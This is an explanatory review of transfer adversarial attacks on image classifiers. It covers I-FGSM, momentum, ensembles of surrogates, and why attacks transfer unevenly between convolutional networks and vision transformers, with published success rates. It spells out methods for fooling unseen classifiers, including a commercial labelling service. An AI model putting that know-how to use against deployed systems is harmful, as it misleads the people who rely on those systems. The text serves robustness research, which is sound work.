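# Mixing convolutional networks and vision transformers as surrogates for transfer attacks

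## Transfer attacks and the two main kinds of image classifier

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "washer" or "sled dog" to a picture. Small, deliberate changes to the pixels can make it return the wrong label. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes an adversarial image as one that the classifier gets wrong but that a person cannot tell apart from a clean, correctly labelled picture. Random noise does not have the same effect, even when it is much larger than the adversarial change.

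An attacker with white-box access has the classifier's weights and can calculate the harmful changes directly. Black-box attacks work without the weights. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred methods, sorts black-box attacks by whether the attacker can get the system's numerical scores, only its final label, or nothing at all. Transfer attacks belong to the last group. The attacker builds the adversarial image on a surrogate model, which is open to inspection, and then tries it on the target model (called the "victim" in many papers) without having to query the target beforehand.

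The size of the change has to be capped, or the attacker could replace the image with a different one. The usual cap is the perturbation budget ε, the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels in either direction. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at 16 levels or below in most of their experiments because people notice such changes as slight noise, if at all.

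An untargeted attack succeeds if the target returns any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance, which is far harder to transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested both on five networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. Untargeted images built on one network fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time, but targeted images produced the chosen label at most 4% of the time. The attacks typically changed each pixel by about 23 levels, well above the budgets now in use, so the untargeted success rates would probably be lower under current budgets.

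The attack success rate is the percentage of adversarial images that the target misclassifies, but papers differ on which images they count. Liu and colleagues used only 100 pictures that all five of their networks labelled correctly. Wang and colleagues' benchmark divides by all adversarial images, whether or not the target recognized the clean versions. Suppose a target mislabels 200 of 1,000 clean pictures, and an attack makes it mislabel 80 of the other 800. The success rate is 28% if all pictures count, but 10% if only those the target originally had right count. Mistakes the model would make without any attack probably account for much of the benchmark's success rate against an adversarially trained model (one trained on adversarial images so that it resists them), which is 39.7% under a weak attack and 40.6% under a stronger one.

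### Building the image

Most transfer attacks start from the iterative fast gradient sign method, or I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative method". It repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L( f(xₜ), y ) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, starting from the clean image x₀, f is the surrogate, and y is the correct label. The loss L grows as the surrogate gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. The step size α sets how far each pixel moves per step, and Clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. Training uses the same kind of gradient to adjust a network's weights so that the loss falls, whereas the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the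 image so that the loss rises.

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, Clip keeps a pixel that starts at 120 between 112 and 128. Suppose the gradient at that pixel is +0.003 at the first step. Its sign is +1, so the pixel goes to 122. At the second step, the surrogate processes the altered image and the gradient is +0.4. This is over a hundred times larger, but the sign is still +1, so the pixel goes to 124. If the second gradient had been negative, the pixel would have returned to 120. Two more upward steps from 124 would bring it to 128, and Clip would stop it from rising further.

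Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023) used those settings for 20 steps in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, so a pixel can reach its limit in four steps and has sixteen left in which to change direction. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255 and a budget of 16/255, so a pixel reaches its limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. Such differences are one reason not to compare success rates across papers too closely.

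I-FGSM fools the surrogate almost every time but transfers poorly to other networks. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* that I-FGSM images built on Inception-v3 fooled that network 99.9% of the time but fooled a 152-layer ResNet only 8.9% of the time. Images made with a single large step fooled Inception-v3 less often (64.6%) and the ResNet more often (21.7%). They attribute this to overfitting, because many small steps fit the image to quirks of one network's weights.

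Two additions reduce the problem. Momentum (MI-FGSM), from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), adds a running total of past gradients to each new one, so that a single unusual gradient is less likely to reverse the attack's direction. Random resizing, from Xie and colleagues, changes the image's size and pads its borders at random before some of the gradient calculations, so that the perturbation cannot rely on exact pixel positions. Combining the two, in an attack known as DI-MI-FGSM, raised the success rate on the 152-layer ResNet from 8.9% to 47.9%. However, *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that resizing can weaken attacks built on robust surrogates.

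All the networks in those tests shared a basic design. Attacks succeed much less often when the target is a vision transformer. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, adversarial images built on the 50-layer ResNet fooled a ViT 7.5% of the time with I-FGSM, 14.5% with momentum and 27.5% with momentum and resizing.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, passes small filters over the image. A filter is a grid of weights, often 3×3, and its output at each position depends only on the pixels under it. The same weights apply at every position, so shifting an object in the picture shifts the filter's response to it. The area of the image that can influence an output is called its receptive field. With 3×3 filters, it covers 3×3 pixels after one layer, 5×5 after two and 7×7 after three. It grows faster in practice because networks also shrink the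 grid of outputs between layers. Even so, information from opposite corners of the picture meets only late in the network.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) dropped most of this in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their vision transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into square patches, usually 16 pixels on a side. At that size, a 224×224 image gives 196 patches. The network flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 × 3 colour channels), multiplies the list by a learned matrix, and adds a learned code for the patch's position. The result is a token, like those a language model makes from pieces of words.

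The tokens then go through layers of self-attention, each of which computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the layer takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token, divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and turns the results into weights that sum to 1. The new content of token i is the average of all the values, using these weights. Even in the first layer, a patch in one corner of the image can therefore draw on a patch in the opposite corner. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in trained ViTs, some parts of the lowest layers spread their weights over most of the image, while others concentrate them on nearby patches.

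A ViT has some locality bias, because cutting the image into patches groups neighbouring pixels together, as *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) points out. But this bias is much weaker than a CNN's, and the ViT has to learn most spatial relations from data.

A few models appear in almost every experiment on transfer between the two families. The standard CNN is ResNet, whose layers add their output to their input instead of replacing it. The 50 in ResNet-50 is the number of layers. Inception is an older CNN that runs filters of several sizes in parallel. BiT (Big Transfer) is a group of large ResNets with altered normalization layers. The "transfer" in its name refers to reusing a trained network for a new task, not to transfer attacks.

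ViT comes in several sizes; ViT-B/16 is the Base model with 16-pixel patches. DeiT has the same design as ViT but a different training method, so it does well when trained only on ImageNet-1K, the standard set of 1.28 million labelled images. The original ViT needed far more data.

Swin is harder to classify because it uses attention, like a ViT, but also local windows and a shrinking grid, like a CNN. Every patch in a ViT exchanges information with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of patches. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses patches of only 4×4 pixels, which gives 3,136 patches in a 224×224 image and nearly ten million pairs. It therefore computes attention only within windows of 7×7 patches, which reduces the number of pairs to about 154,000. The next layer shifts the windows by a few patches so that information can cross the old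 borders, and deeper layers merge neighbouring patches into a coarser grid.

ConvNeXt, by contrast, is a convolutional network redesigned to resemble Swin. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) modified a ResNet-50 step by step, without adding attention. They replaced the first layers with one that cuts the image into 4×4 patches, enlarged the main filters from 3×3 to 7×7, and used fewer normalization and activation layers. A modern training recipe alone raised the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, and the design changes then raised it above that of the matching Swin model.

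Swin and ConvNeXt are the hybrids among these seven models, meaning that they have both convolutional and attention-like design features. Swin still belongs to the ViT family, and ConvNeXt is still a CNN because all its parts are convolutional. Dosovitskiy and colleagues use "hybrid" more narrowly, for a ViT that takes its patches from the output of a CNN instead of from raw pixels. Attack transfer does not always follow the division between CNNs and ViTs. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) grouped 69 classifiers by how readily attacks transfer between them, and placed the small ConvNeXt in the same group as the small Swin, not with the ResNets.

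### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker who does not know the target can hedge by using more than one surrogate. Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed this in their 2016 paper, on the hypothesis that an image which fools several models is more likely to fool another. The plain version averages the surrogates' outputs and treats the average as if it came from a single network:

L( w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x), y )

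The f's are the k surrogates, and the weights w are non-negative and sum to 1. Most experiments use equal weights. The attacker takes the gradient of this loss and applies the I-FGSM update as before, with or without momentum and resizing. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the networks assign to each label. Dong and colleagues compared this with averaging the losses and with averaging the logits, the raw scores that a network converts to probabilities, and found that averaging the logits worked best.

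The attack adds up the surrogates' weighted contributions at each pixel, and the sign function keeps only the direction of the total. If one of two surrogates contributes +0.5 at some pixel and the other −0.3, the total is positive, and the pixel goes up by a full step, as if both contributions had been positive. This matters little when the surrogates' contributions mostly have the same sign. Those of CNNs and ViTs often do not, as Chen and colleagues found in 2023 and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) reports again. A line of newer methods replaces the plain average for that reason.

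Even so, the early results were strong. Liu and colleagues built images on four of their five networks and attacked the fifth, leaving out each network in turn. Untargeted images fooled the left-out network at least 94% of the time, with smaller changes to the picture than their single-surrogate attacks had needed. They also submitted targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. By their own subjective scoring, 76% of the images from an ensemble received irrelevant labels, compared with 57% of those from a single network. But all five networks were CNNs, and three of them were ResNets, so the surrogates usually included networks closely related to the one left out.

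A single-family ensemble contains only CNNs or only ViTs, while a mixed ensemble contains both. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a momentum attack using a plain average over four CNNs fooled a Swin 65.3% of the time and a ViT 32.2% of the time. The same attack using the ResNet-50 alone fooled them 28.1% and 14.5% of the time. Using four CNNs instead of one more than doubled both rates, but about two-thirds of the attacks on the ViT still failed.

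An attack can also close that gap with a single surrogate. OPS, a recent method in the same benchmark, reached 90.6% on the ViT with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes OPS as optimizing over many altered versions of the surrogate, which amounts to making an ensemble from one network.

Whatever update rule the attacker uses, they must also decide which surrogates to combine when the target is unknown. Adding a ViT to a set of CNNs is a natural choice, but every added model takes more memory and computing time. The two families are also not equally effective as surrogates. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that attacks transfer more easily from ViT-B/16 to Inception-v3 than in the other direction. Surrogates can also differ in their training data or in whether they were adversarially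 trained, and either difference might matter more than the architecture.

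## How attacks transfer between convolutional networks and vision transformers

How easily an attack crosses between the two families depends on which one supplies the surrogate, so each direction needs its own success rate. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, take m images that classifiers i and j both label correctly, build an adversarial version of each on i, and record the fraction that j gets wrong:

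t(i→j) = (1/m) × (number of images xₖ for which Cⱼ( Aᵢ(xₖ, yₖ) ) ≠ yₖ)

Here yₖ is the correct label of image xₖ, Aᵢ(xₖ, yₖ) is the adversarial image that the attack builds on classifier i, and Cⱼ gives the label that classifier j returns. To get t(j→i), the experimenter runs the attack again with j's gradients and tests the new images on i. The two rates come from different adversarial images and different targets, so they can differ. Their difference is the transfer asymmetry.

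Attacks can transfer from one classifier to another but not back, even on an image of two pixels. Suppose classifiers i and j each compute a score and return the correct label as long as the score is above zero. Raising pixel a by one level adds 4 to i's score and 2 to j's. Raising pixel b by one level adds 1 to i's score and subtracts 1 from j's. Both scores start at 2, and the attack may move each pixel by one level. The best attack on i lowers both pixels, which cuts i's score by 5 but j's by only 1, so it fools i but doesn't transfer to j. The best attack on j lowers a and raises b, which cuts both scores by 3, so it fools j and transfers to i.

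### What one pair of rates leaves open

If attacks transfer better from a ViT to a CNN than the other way, there are two possible causes. Attacks built on the ViT may travel unusually well, or the ViT may be unusually hard to fool. As a rough model, let t(i→j) be s(i) + v(j), where s(i) is how well attacks built on i travel and v(j) is how vulnerable j is. Then

t(i→j) − t(j→i) = [ s(i) − s(j) ] + [ v(j) − v(i) ]

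and a single pair of rates gives only the total. A third model k separates the two parts. Attacking k from both i and j shows which is the better surrogate, and attacking both of them from k shows which is the harder target. The weakness of this method is kinship. If k resembles j more than i, attacks will pass more easily between k and j in both directions, and j will look like both a better surrogate and an easier target than it is.

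Papers also count successes differently. Mahmood and colleagues exclude images that either model misclassified before the attack. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, use images that all their surrogates label correctly and count only the adversarial images that fooled the surrogate. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* divides by all adversarial images, as Wang and colleagues do. Comparing two transfer directions within a paper is therefore safer than comparing one direction across papers.

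### The 2021 study

On ImageNet, Mahmood and colleagues tested seven models in every pairing. Three were ViTs: ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 with 224-pixel images, and ViT-L/16 with 512-pixel images. The others were ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and two BiT models. Each pair had its own 1,000 images, and the budget was ε = 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 16/255. They ran three attacks on each pair (a single large gradient step, a many-step attack much like I-FGSM, and MI-FGSM) and reported whichever transferred best, so the results for the two directions of a pair may come from different attacks.

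Transferring attacks from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 gave 44.0%, and the reverse gave 23.8%. Replacing ViT-B/16 with the 224-pixel ViT-L/16 made the gap slightly wider, with 43.7% from ViT-L/16 to ResNet-50 and 18.8% in the reverse direction. These directions assume that the rows of the paper's results table are surrogates. The paper's text and caption contradict each other on whether the rows are surrogates or targets, but its worked examples only make sense if they are surrogates.

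Attacks transferred at similar rates in both directions between the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 and ResNet-50, 28.4% from the ViT and 24.7% from the ResNet. With ResNet-152 the order reversed, to 23.2% from the ViT and 26.6% from the ResNet. Each rate was measured on 1,000 images, so sampling error alone can produce differences of three or four points, and neither result is good evidence of an asymmetry. The 224-pixel ViT-L/16 had a much larger gap with ResNet-50, 43.7% from the ViT and 18.8% from the ResNet. The gap was smaller at 512 pixels mostly because the 512-pixel model was a much weaker surrogate, though it was also a somewhat easier target. Its adversarial images have to be shrunk for a 224-pixel model, which probably destroys part of the perturbation.

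The BiT models can serve as a third model for comparing ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 as both targets and surrogates. Attacks built on the smaller BiT fooled ViT-B/16 9.8% of the time and ResNet-50 24.7% of the time. Attacks built on ResNet-50 fooled the same BiT 55.3% of the time, against 40.8% for those built on ViT-B/16. By this comparison, the asymmetry in transfer between the two comes entirely from ViT-B/16 being harder to fool. But BiT is itself a modified ResNet, which favours transfer to and from ResNet-50. The differences were smaller with the larger BiT, where ViT-B/16 was a slightly better surrogate (27.4% against 24.4%) and still the harder target (8.2% against 15.1%).

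In these figures, transfer is also asymmetric between two CNNs. Attacks made on ResNet-50 fooled the smaller BiT more than twice as often as attacks made on the BiT fooled ResNet-50. This 31-point gap is larger than the 20-point gap between the two directions for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, though the two CNNs differ in training, among other things.

### The same attack in both directions

Yu and colleagues used the same attack in both directions, which removes one ambiguity in the 2021 figures. They built adversarial images on seven models and tested them on 18, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures and a perturbation budget of 16/255. For each of the six attacks they ran on both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the success rate from the ViT to the ResNet was 2.8 to 5.1 times as high as the rate from the ResNet to the ViT. With plain projected gradient descent, the many-step attack that Mahmood and colleagues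 also used, the rates were 10.2% from the ViT to the ResNet and 2.3% in the other direction.

These rates are far below the 2021 ones, although the budget is almost the same. The 2021 figures are higher partly because each is the best of three attacks. The choice of images probably matters too, since an image that seven models all label correctly is likely to be an easy one, which takes a larger perturbation to make a model mislabel.

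*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* gives more recent figures, from November 2025, for seven attacks at 16/255, most of them with ten steps. GI-MI, a momentum attack that first takes a few steps to build up its running total of gradients, transfers worst between the two families. The paper's own attack, AFA, transfers best. It samples many points around the current image to look for a region where the loss stays high, which takes 80 gradient calculations per step, compared with one for I-FGSM. The table gives success rates in percent for matched pairs, always with ViT-B/16 as the ViT.

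| CNN | Attack | Measured by | ViT to CNN | CNN to ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Best of three | Mahmood and colleagues | 44.0 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Projected gradient descent | Yu and colleagues | 10.2 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Momentum | Yu and colleagues | 21.6 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Random resizing | Yu and colleagues | 36.7 | 7.1 |
| Inception-v3 | GI-MI | *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* | 66.6 | 20.4 |
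| Inception-v3 | AFA | *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* | 84.1 | 56.7 |
| ResNet-101 | GI-MI | *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* | 75.6 | 19.6 |
| ResNet-101 | AFA | *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* | 88.2 | 55.1 |

The 2025 figures can be used for another test with a third model, ResNet-101, as the common target. Under GI-MI, attacks built on ViT-B/16 fooled it 75.6% of the time, and attacks built on Inception-v3 only 59.7%. Inception-v3 should have had the advantage because it is also a CNN, so this is fairly strong evidence that ViT-B/16 is the better surrogate of the two. ViT-B/16 was also the harder target. Attacks built on ResNet-101 fooled it 19.6% of the time and Inception-v3 63.8%, though Inception-v3 looks easier in this comparison because it shares the CNN architecture with the surrogate. ViT-B/16 therefore seems to be both a better surrogate and a harder target, and the 2021 figures, with BiT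 as the third model, may have hidden the ViT's strength as a surrogate.

Yu and colleagues reach a similar result by testing each surrogate against all 18 of their targets, including the surrogate itself. With random resizing, an image built on ViT-B/16 fooled 9.4 targets on average, against 7.0 for ResNet-50. About 5.6% of the images from ViT-B/16 fooled every target, against 0.7% of those from ResNet-50, even though 11 of the 18 targets are CNNs or networks derived from CNNs, which should favour the ResNet. The lead over other CNNs is smaller. With momentum in place of resizing, images from ViT-B/16 fooled 7.7 targets on average, against 7.5 for DenseNet-121, a CNN in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier ones.

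Swin-B, also a transformer, did worse on that average than both ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, with 5.5 targets under random resizing. A model is therefore not a good surrogate just because it is a vision transformer.

### Transfer within each family

Attacks usually transfer best between closely related models. In the 2021 study, attacks between ViT-B/16 and the 224-pixel ViT-L/16 succeeded about 90% of the time in either direction, and attacks between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 about 88%. But attacks can transfer as poorly to a distant model in the same family as to a model in the other family. In Yu and colleagues' tests with momentum, attacks built on ViT-B/16 succeeded 62.7% of the time on the smaller ViT-S/16, 38.4% on DeiT-B/16 and only 18.7% on Swin-B, compared with 39.3% on VGG-16, an old and simple CNN. Momentum attacks built on ResNet-50 succeeded 67.1% of the time on DenseNet-121 but only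 27.6% on Inception-v3, also a CNN, and 10.1% on ViT-S/16.

Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark compares far more attacks, again at 16/255. Most of them use ResNet-50 as the surrogate. MI-FGSM succeeded 50% of the time on average against the three other CNNs and 23% against four transformers (ViT, Swin, and two designs that borrow from CNNs, PiT and Visformer).

The benchmark also includes ten attacks designed for transformers, which use a ViT as the surrogate. For eight of them, the average success rate on the four CNNs was within ten points of the average on PiT, Visformer and Swin. The other two, SETR and ATA, did clearly better on the CNNs (69% against 53% for SETR, 51% against 12% for ATA). Among the eight, TGR shrinks the gradients inside the ViT and masks the most extreme ones, and it averaged 69% on both families. The strongest, LL2S, randomly thins out and shuffles parts of the attention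 layers during the attack, and it averaged 84% on the CNNs and 86% on the transformers. By contrast, the success rate of a basic attack from a ResNet-50 falls by more than half when the target is a transformer instead of a CNN.

The benchmark has no attack that starts from both ResNet-50 and a ViT, so it contains no matched pairs like those in the table above. Its ResNet-50 may also differ from the one in older papers. Wang and colleagues note that the standard ResNet weights have changed, and that the newer ones are more robust because they were trained with stronger data augmentation. ResNet-50 is therefore probably easier to attack in papers that use the old weights.

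Attacks that do not follow gradients image by image also succeed less often on transformers than on CNNs. *NAT* (2025) trains a generator, a network that produces the perturbation in a single pass, against VGG-16. Its average fooling rate was 84.0% across 16 architectures but only 25.0% across seven transformers, where the best rival generator reached 18.9%. If the attacker can submit 10 differently generated versions of each picture, the rate on transformers rises to 44.9%, and with 40 versions to 53.5%, but this requires querying the target.

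### Where the gap shrinks or reverses

A stronger attack narrows the gap between the two directions, mainly by raising the lower success rate. In the 2025 figures, replacing GI-MI with AFA raised the rate from Inception-v3 to ViT-B/16 by 36 points and the rate in the opposite direction by 18 points. The difference is partly because a rate of 67% has less room to rise than a rate of 20%. Odds (successes per failure) have no such ceiling, and the gap in odds still shrinks by about half. The odds of success were nearly eight times higher from ViT to CNN than from CNN to ViT under GI-MI, and four times higher under AFA.

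The benchmark shows the same pattern with a CNN surrogate. From ResNet-50, MEF, the strongest of its attacks that change how the gradient is calculated, averaged 94% on the other CNNs and 82% on the transformers, while OPS averaged 99% and 95%. The highest rate from ResNet-50 to ViT, 90.6% with OPS, is above the highest rate from a ViT to ResNet-50, 76.8% with LL2S. The choice of attack can therefore matter more than the choice between these two surrogates, but the two attacks are too different for this comparison to show that ResNet-50 is the better surrogate.

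The method used to strengthen an attack also affects how well it transfers between architectures. Yu and colleagues compared two methods that modify the gradient calculation in ResNet-50: SGM, which gives more weight to the connections that skip over layers, and LinBP, which ignores some of the network's nonlinear steps. LinBP was better against the CNN DenseNet-121 (92.9% vs. 84.6%), while SGM was better against ViT-B/16 (13.4% vs. 9.5%). Tuning an attack on CNN targets alone may therefore leave a wider gap between CNN and transformer targets than necessary. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches for the perturbation in the compressed code of an image generator instead of in the pixels. With CNN surrogates, its gains over earlier attacks were largest on transformer targets.

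The target's size affects transfer more than the surrogate's, and larger ViTs are harder to fool. In Yu and colleagues' tests, attacks built on ResNet-50 with random resizing fooled ViT-S/16 12.1% of the time, ViT-B/16 7.1% and ViT-L/16 2.9%.

The same is true of CNNs, as *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found by attacking large models from small ones. Its attack, MIG, uses momentum and averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from black to the actual picture, with a budget of 16/255. The paper reports the target's remaining accuracy, so a lower figure means better transfer. Images built on MobileNetV2, a small CNN, reduced both ViT-B/16 and EfficientNetV2-L, a CNN with 119 million parameters, to 60.35% accuracy. The two targets had started at nearly the same accuracy (83.8% and 84.35%), so against this surrogate the large modern CNN was as hard to fool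 as the ViT.

Awad and colleagues' figures also give a rough comparison of the two directions when the surrogate is small. Seven large CNNs lost an average of 47% of their clean accuracy to attacks built on ViT-Tiny, while ViT-B/16 lost an average of 37% to attacks built on three small CNNs. The best of the three, EfficientNet-B0, closed this modest gap with attacks that reduced ViT-B/16's clean accuracy by 48%. These are not matched pairs, since the small models were only surrogates and the large ones only targets, but they suggest that some of the asymmetry in other tables comes from pairing a large ViT with an older CNN.

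Changing the dataset can reverse which family's attacks transfer better. Besides ImageNet, Mahmood and colleagues tested eight models at ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32×32-pixel pictures with 10 and 100 labels. On CIFAR-10 the usual pattern held, and attacks from ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-56 13.9% of the time, against 9.0% in the other direction. On CIFAR-100, attacks from ViT-B/16 succeeded 9.0% of the time and attacks from ResNet-56 22.2%. The same reversal appeared in all eight pairings of the four ViTs and two ResNets they tested.

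Most of that change came from the ViTs becoming easier to fool, not from the ResNets becoming much better surrogates. Attacks built on the smaller BiT fooled ViT-B/16 10.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 25.0% on CIFAR-100, almost the same rise as for attacks built on ResNet-56. The ResNets became slightly harder to fool with attacks built on either ViTs or BiTs. Attacks still transferred better from ViTs to BiTs than the reverse on both datasets, so even on CIFAR-100, which direction transfers better depends on the choice of CNN.

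*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports that, on medical images, attacks among ViTs succeeded between 91.1% and 93.4% of the time, whichever ViT was the surrogate. Among CNNs, the rates ranged from 72% to 82.4%, depending on which network was the surrogate and which was the target. Transfer was therefore more uniform among ViTs in that setting, unlike on ImageNet, where Swin-B resisted most of the attacks that Yu and colleagues built on ViT-B/16.

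## Why transfer is easier in one direction

In those tests, ViT-B/16 seems to be both a better surrogate than the CNNs and a harder target, and the two results may have different causes. Researchers have proposed four explanations: CNNs rely on finer patterns than ViTs do, the two families use different parts of the image, ordinary attacks make poor use of ViTs, and convolution is too local. Most of the supporting experiments measured something other than transfer.

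### Fine and coarse patterns

The frequency explanation treats an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes, such as a sky that gets lighter towards the horizon. High frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next, such as fine texture and noise. The discrete cosine transform calculates how much of each wave an image or a perturbation contains, so a researcher can see which frequencies a perturbation uses, or remove some of them and check whether it still fools the model.

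Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, argued from frequency to transfer in four steps:

1. Networks learn high-frequency patterns that correlate with the labels but have little to do with the object in the picture.
2. These patterns vary from model to model, so a perturbation that exploits them on one model does little to another.
3. ViTs rely on them less than CNNs do.
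4. An attack on a ViT therefore has to use patterns that other models share, and it transfers better.

They tested step 3 by running a 40-step gradient attack on each model, removing part of the perturbation's frequency spectrum and adding the rest to the clean image. The low-frequency version kept the lowest 32×32 of the 224×224 frequencies (2%), and the high-frequency version kept 192×192 (73%). The table shows each model's remaining accuracy in percent, with a perturbation budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 2.5/255). ViT-B/16-Res is a ViT that takes its patches from the output of a ResNet. MLP-Mixer also cuts the image into patches, but mixes them with fully connected layers instead of attention.

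| Model | Clean pictures | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 | 0.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 50.2 | 47.5 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16-Res | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 60.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 |

The ResNet and ViT-B/16 lost about the same accuracy to the low-frequency part of their perturbations (19 and 20 points), but the high-frequency part left the ResNet with 3.3% accuracy and ViT-B/16 with 33.4%. Putting convolutional layers in front of the ViT gave it most of the CNN's sensitivity to high frequencies, leaving ViT-B/16-Res with only 7.3% accuracy.

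This is a good reason to expect ViTs to be hard targets. If a perturbation built on a CNN does most of its damage through high frequencies, it should do less damage to a network that is less sensitive to them. It is a weaker reason to expect ViTs to be good surrogates, because that depends on step 2, which is too strong as stated. Attacks transferred easily between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 in Mahmood and colleagues' tests, so the patterns that CNN perturbations exploit can't be peculiar to a single network. They may be peculiar to CNNs as a family, which would be enough for the argument, but Shao and colleagues assume this step without testing it.

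Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, found what looks like the opposite. They used DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and plotted the frequency spectrum of the perturbations. Perturbations for ViT-B/16 spread over almost the whole spectrum, while those for ResNet-50 and a BiT model were concentrated at low frequencies. If smoother perturbations transfer better, as Shao and colleagues' argument implies, the CNNs would be the better surrogates.

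The contrast depends partly on the attack. In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) also found that two attacks that cap the change to each pixel produced low-frequency perturbations for a ResNet-50 and perturbations spread over a wider range of frequencies for transformers. But under an attack that caps the sum of all changes, the ResNet's perturbations covered a wider range of frequencies than those of ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16.

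*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) supports Shao and colleagues. The researchers passed whole adversarial pictures and clean pictures through a filter that removes everything above a chosen frequency, then raised that limit step by step. Four CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 were about equally accurate on adversarial and clean pictures when only low frequencies remained. As the filter let more detail through, their accuracy on the adversarial pictures rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on adversarial pictures than on clean ones at low frequencies. The researchers conclude that attacks work through middle and high frequencies against CNNs, and through low and middle frequencies against ViTs.

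These results conflict less than they seem to, because the three studies did not measure the same thing. Paul and Chen measured how much of a perturbation lies at each frequency, while Shao and colleagues measured how much damage each part does. If each of the 1,024 waves in the low-frequency version did four times as much damage as each of the 36,864 in the high-frequency version, a plot of damage per wave would be brightest at low frequencies. The high-frequency waves together would still do nine times as much damage as the low-frequency ones.

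The attacks also differ. DeepFool changes each pixel only as much as needed. The gradient attack in the filtering test uses the sign function, which ignores the size of each gradient and so probably adds high-frequency noise.

The 2025 study also uses smaller images, from CIFAR-10 rather than ImageNet. A 32-pixel-wide image can hold at most 16 full waves from side to side, which is about where Shao and colleagues' low-frequency filter stops. If frequency is measured in waves per image, everything in a CIFAR-10 image would count as low frequency in their ImageNet test. The two studies mean the same thing by "high frequency" only if it is measured in waves per pixel.

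Training data may also matter. Paul and Chen added waves to clean images, one frequency at a time. The median error rate across frequencies was 40.4% for ResNet-50, 16.4% for a large BiT and 7.6% for ViT-L/16. BiT is a CNN, but its error rate was closer to the ViT's than to the ResNet's, and Paul and Chen suggest its larger training set may be one reason. But in Shao and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images kept only 2.2% accuracy against the high-frequency part of its perturbations, no better than the ResNet in the table.

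None of these experiments tested a filtered perturbation on a second model, which is needed to support an argument about transfer. *TESSER* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) comes closer, with an attack on a ViT that blurs the adversarial image slightly at every step so that the perturbation depends less on pixel-level detail. The attack also changes how gradients flow through the ViT. Together, the changes raised success rates by up to 10.9 points on CNNs and 7.2 points on other ViTs, compared with ATT, an earlier attack that weakens some of the ViT's gradients. They also removed 12% of the perturbations' high-frequency energy.

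This supports the idea that fine noise limits transfer. But if blurring helps, ordinary perturbations built on ViTs must contain a fair amount of this noise, which is more consistent with Paul and Chen's wide spectra than with step 4.

### Different parts of the picture

Another explanation is that two CNNs tend to rely on the same regions of an image, while a CNN and a ViT tend to rely on different ones. If a perturbation mainly affects the regions that the surrogate relies on, it will miss much of what a model from the other family uses.

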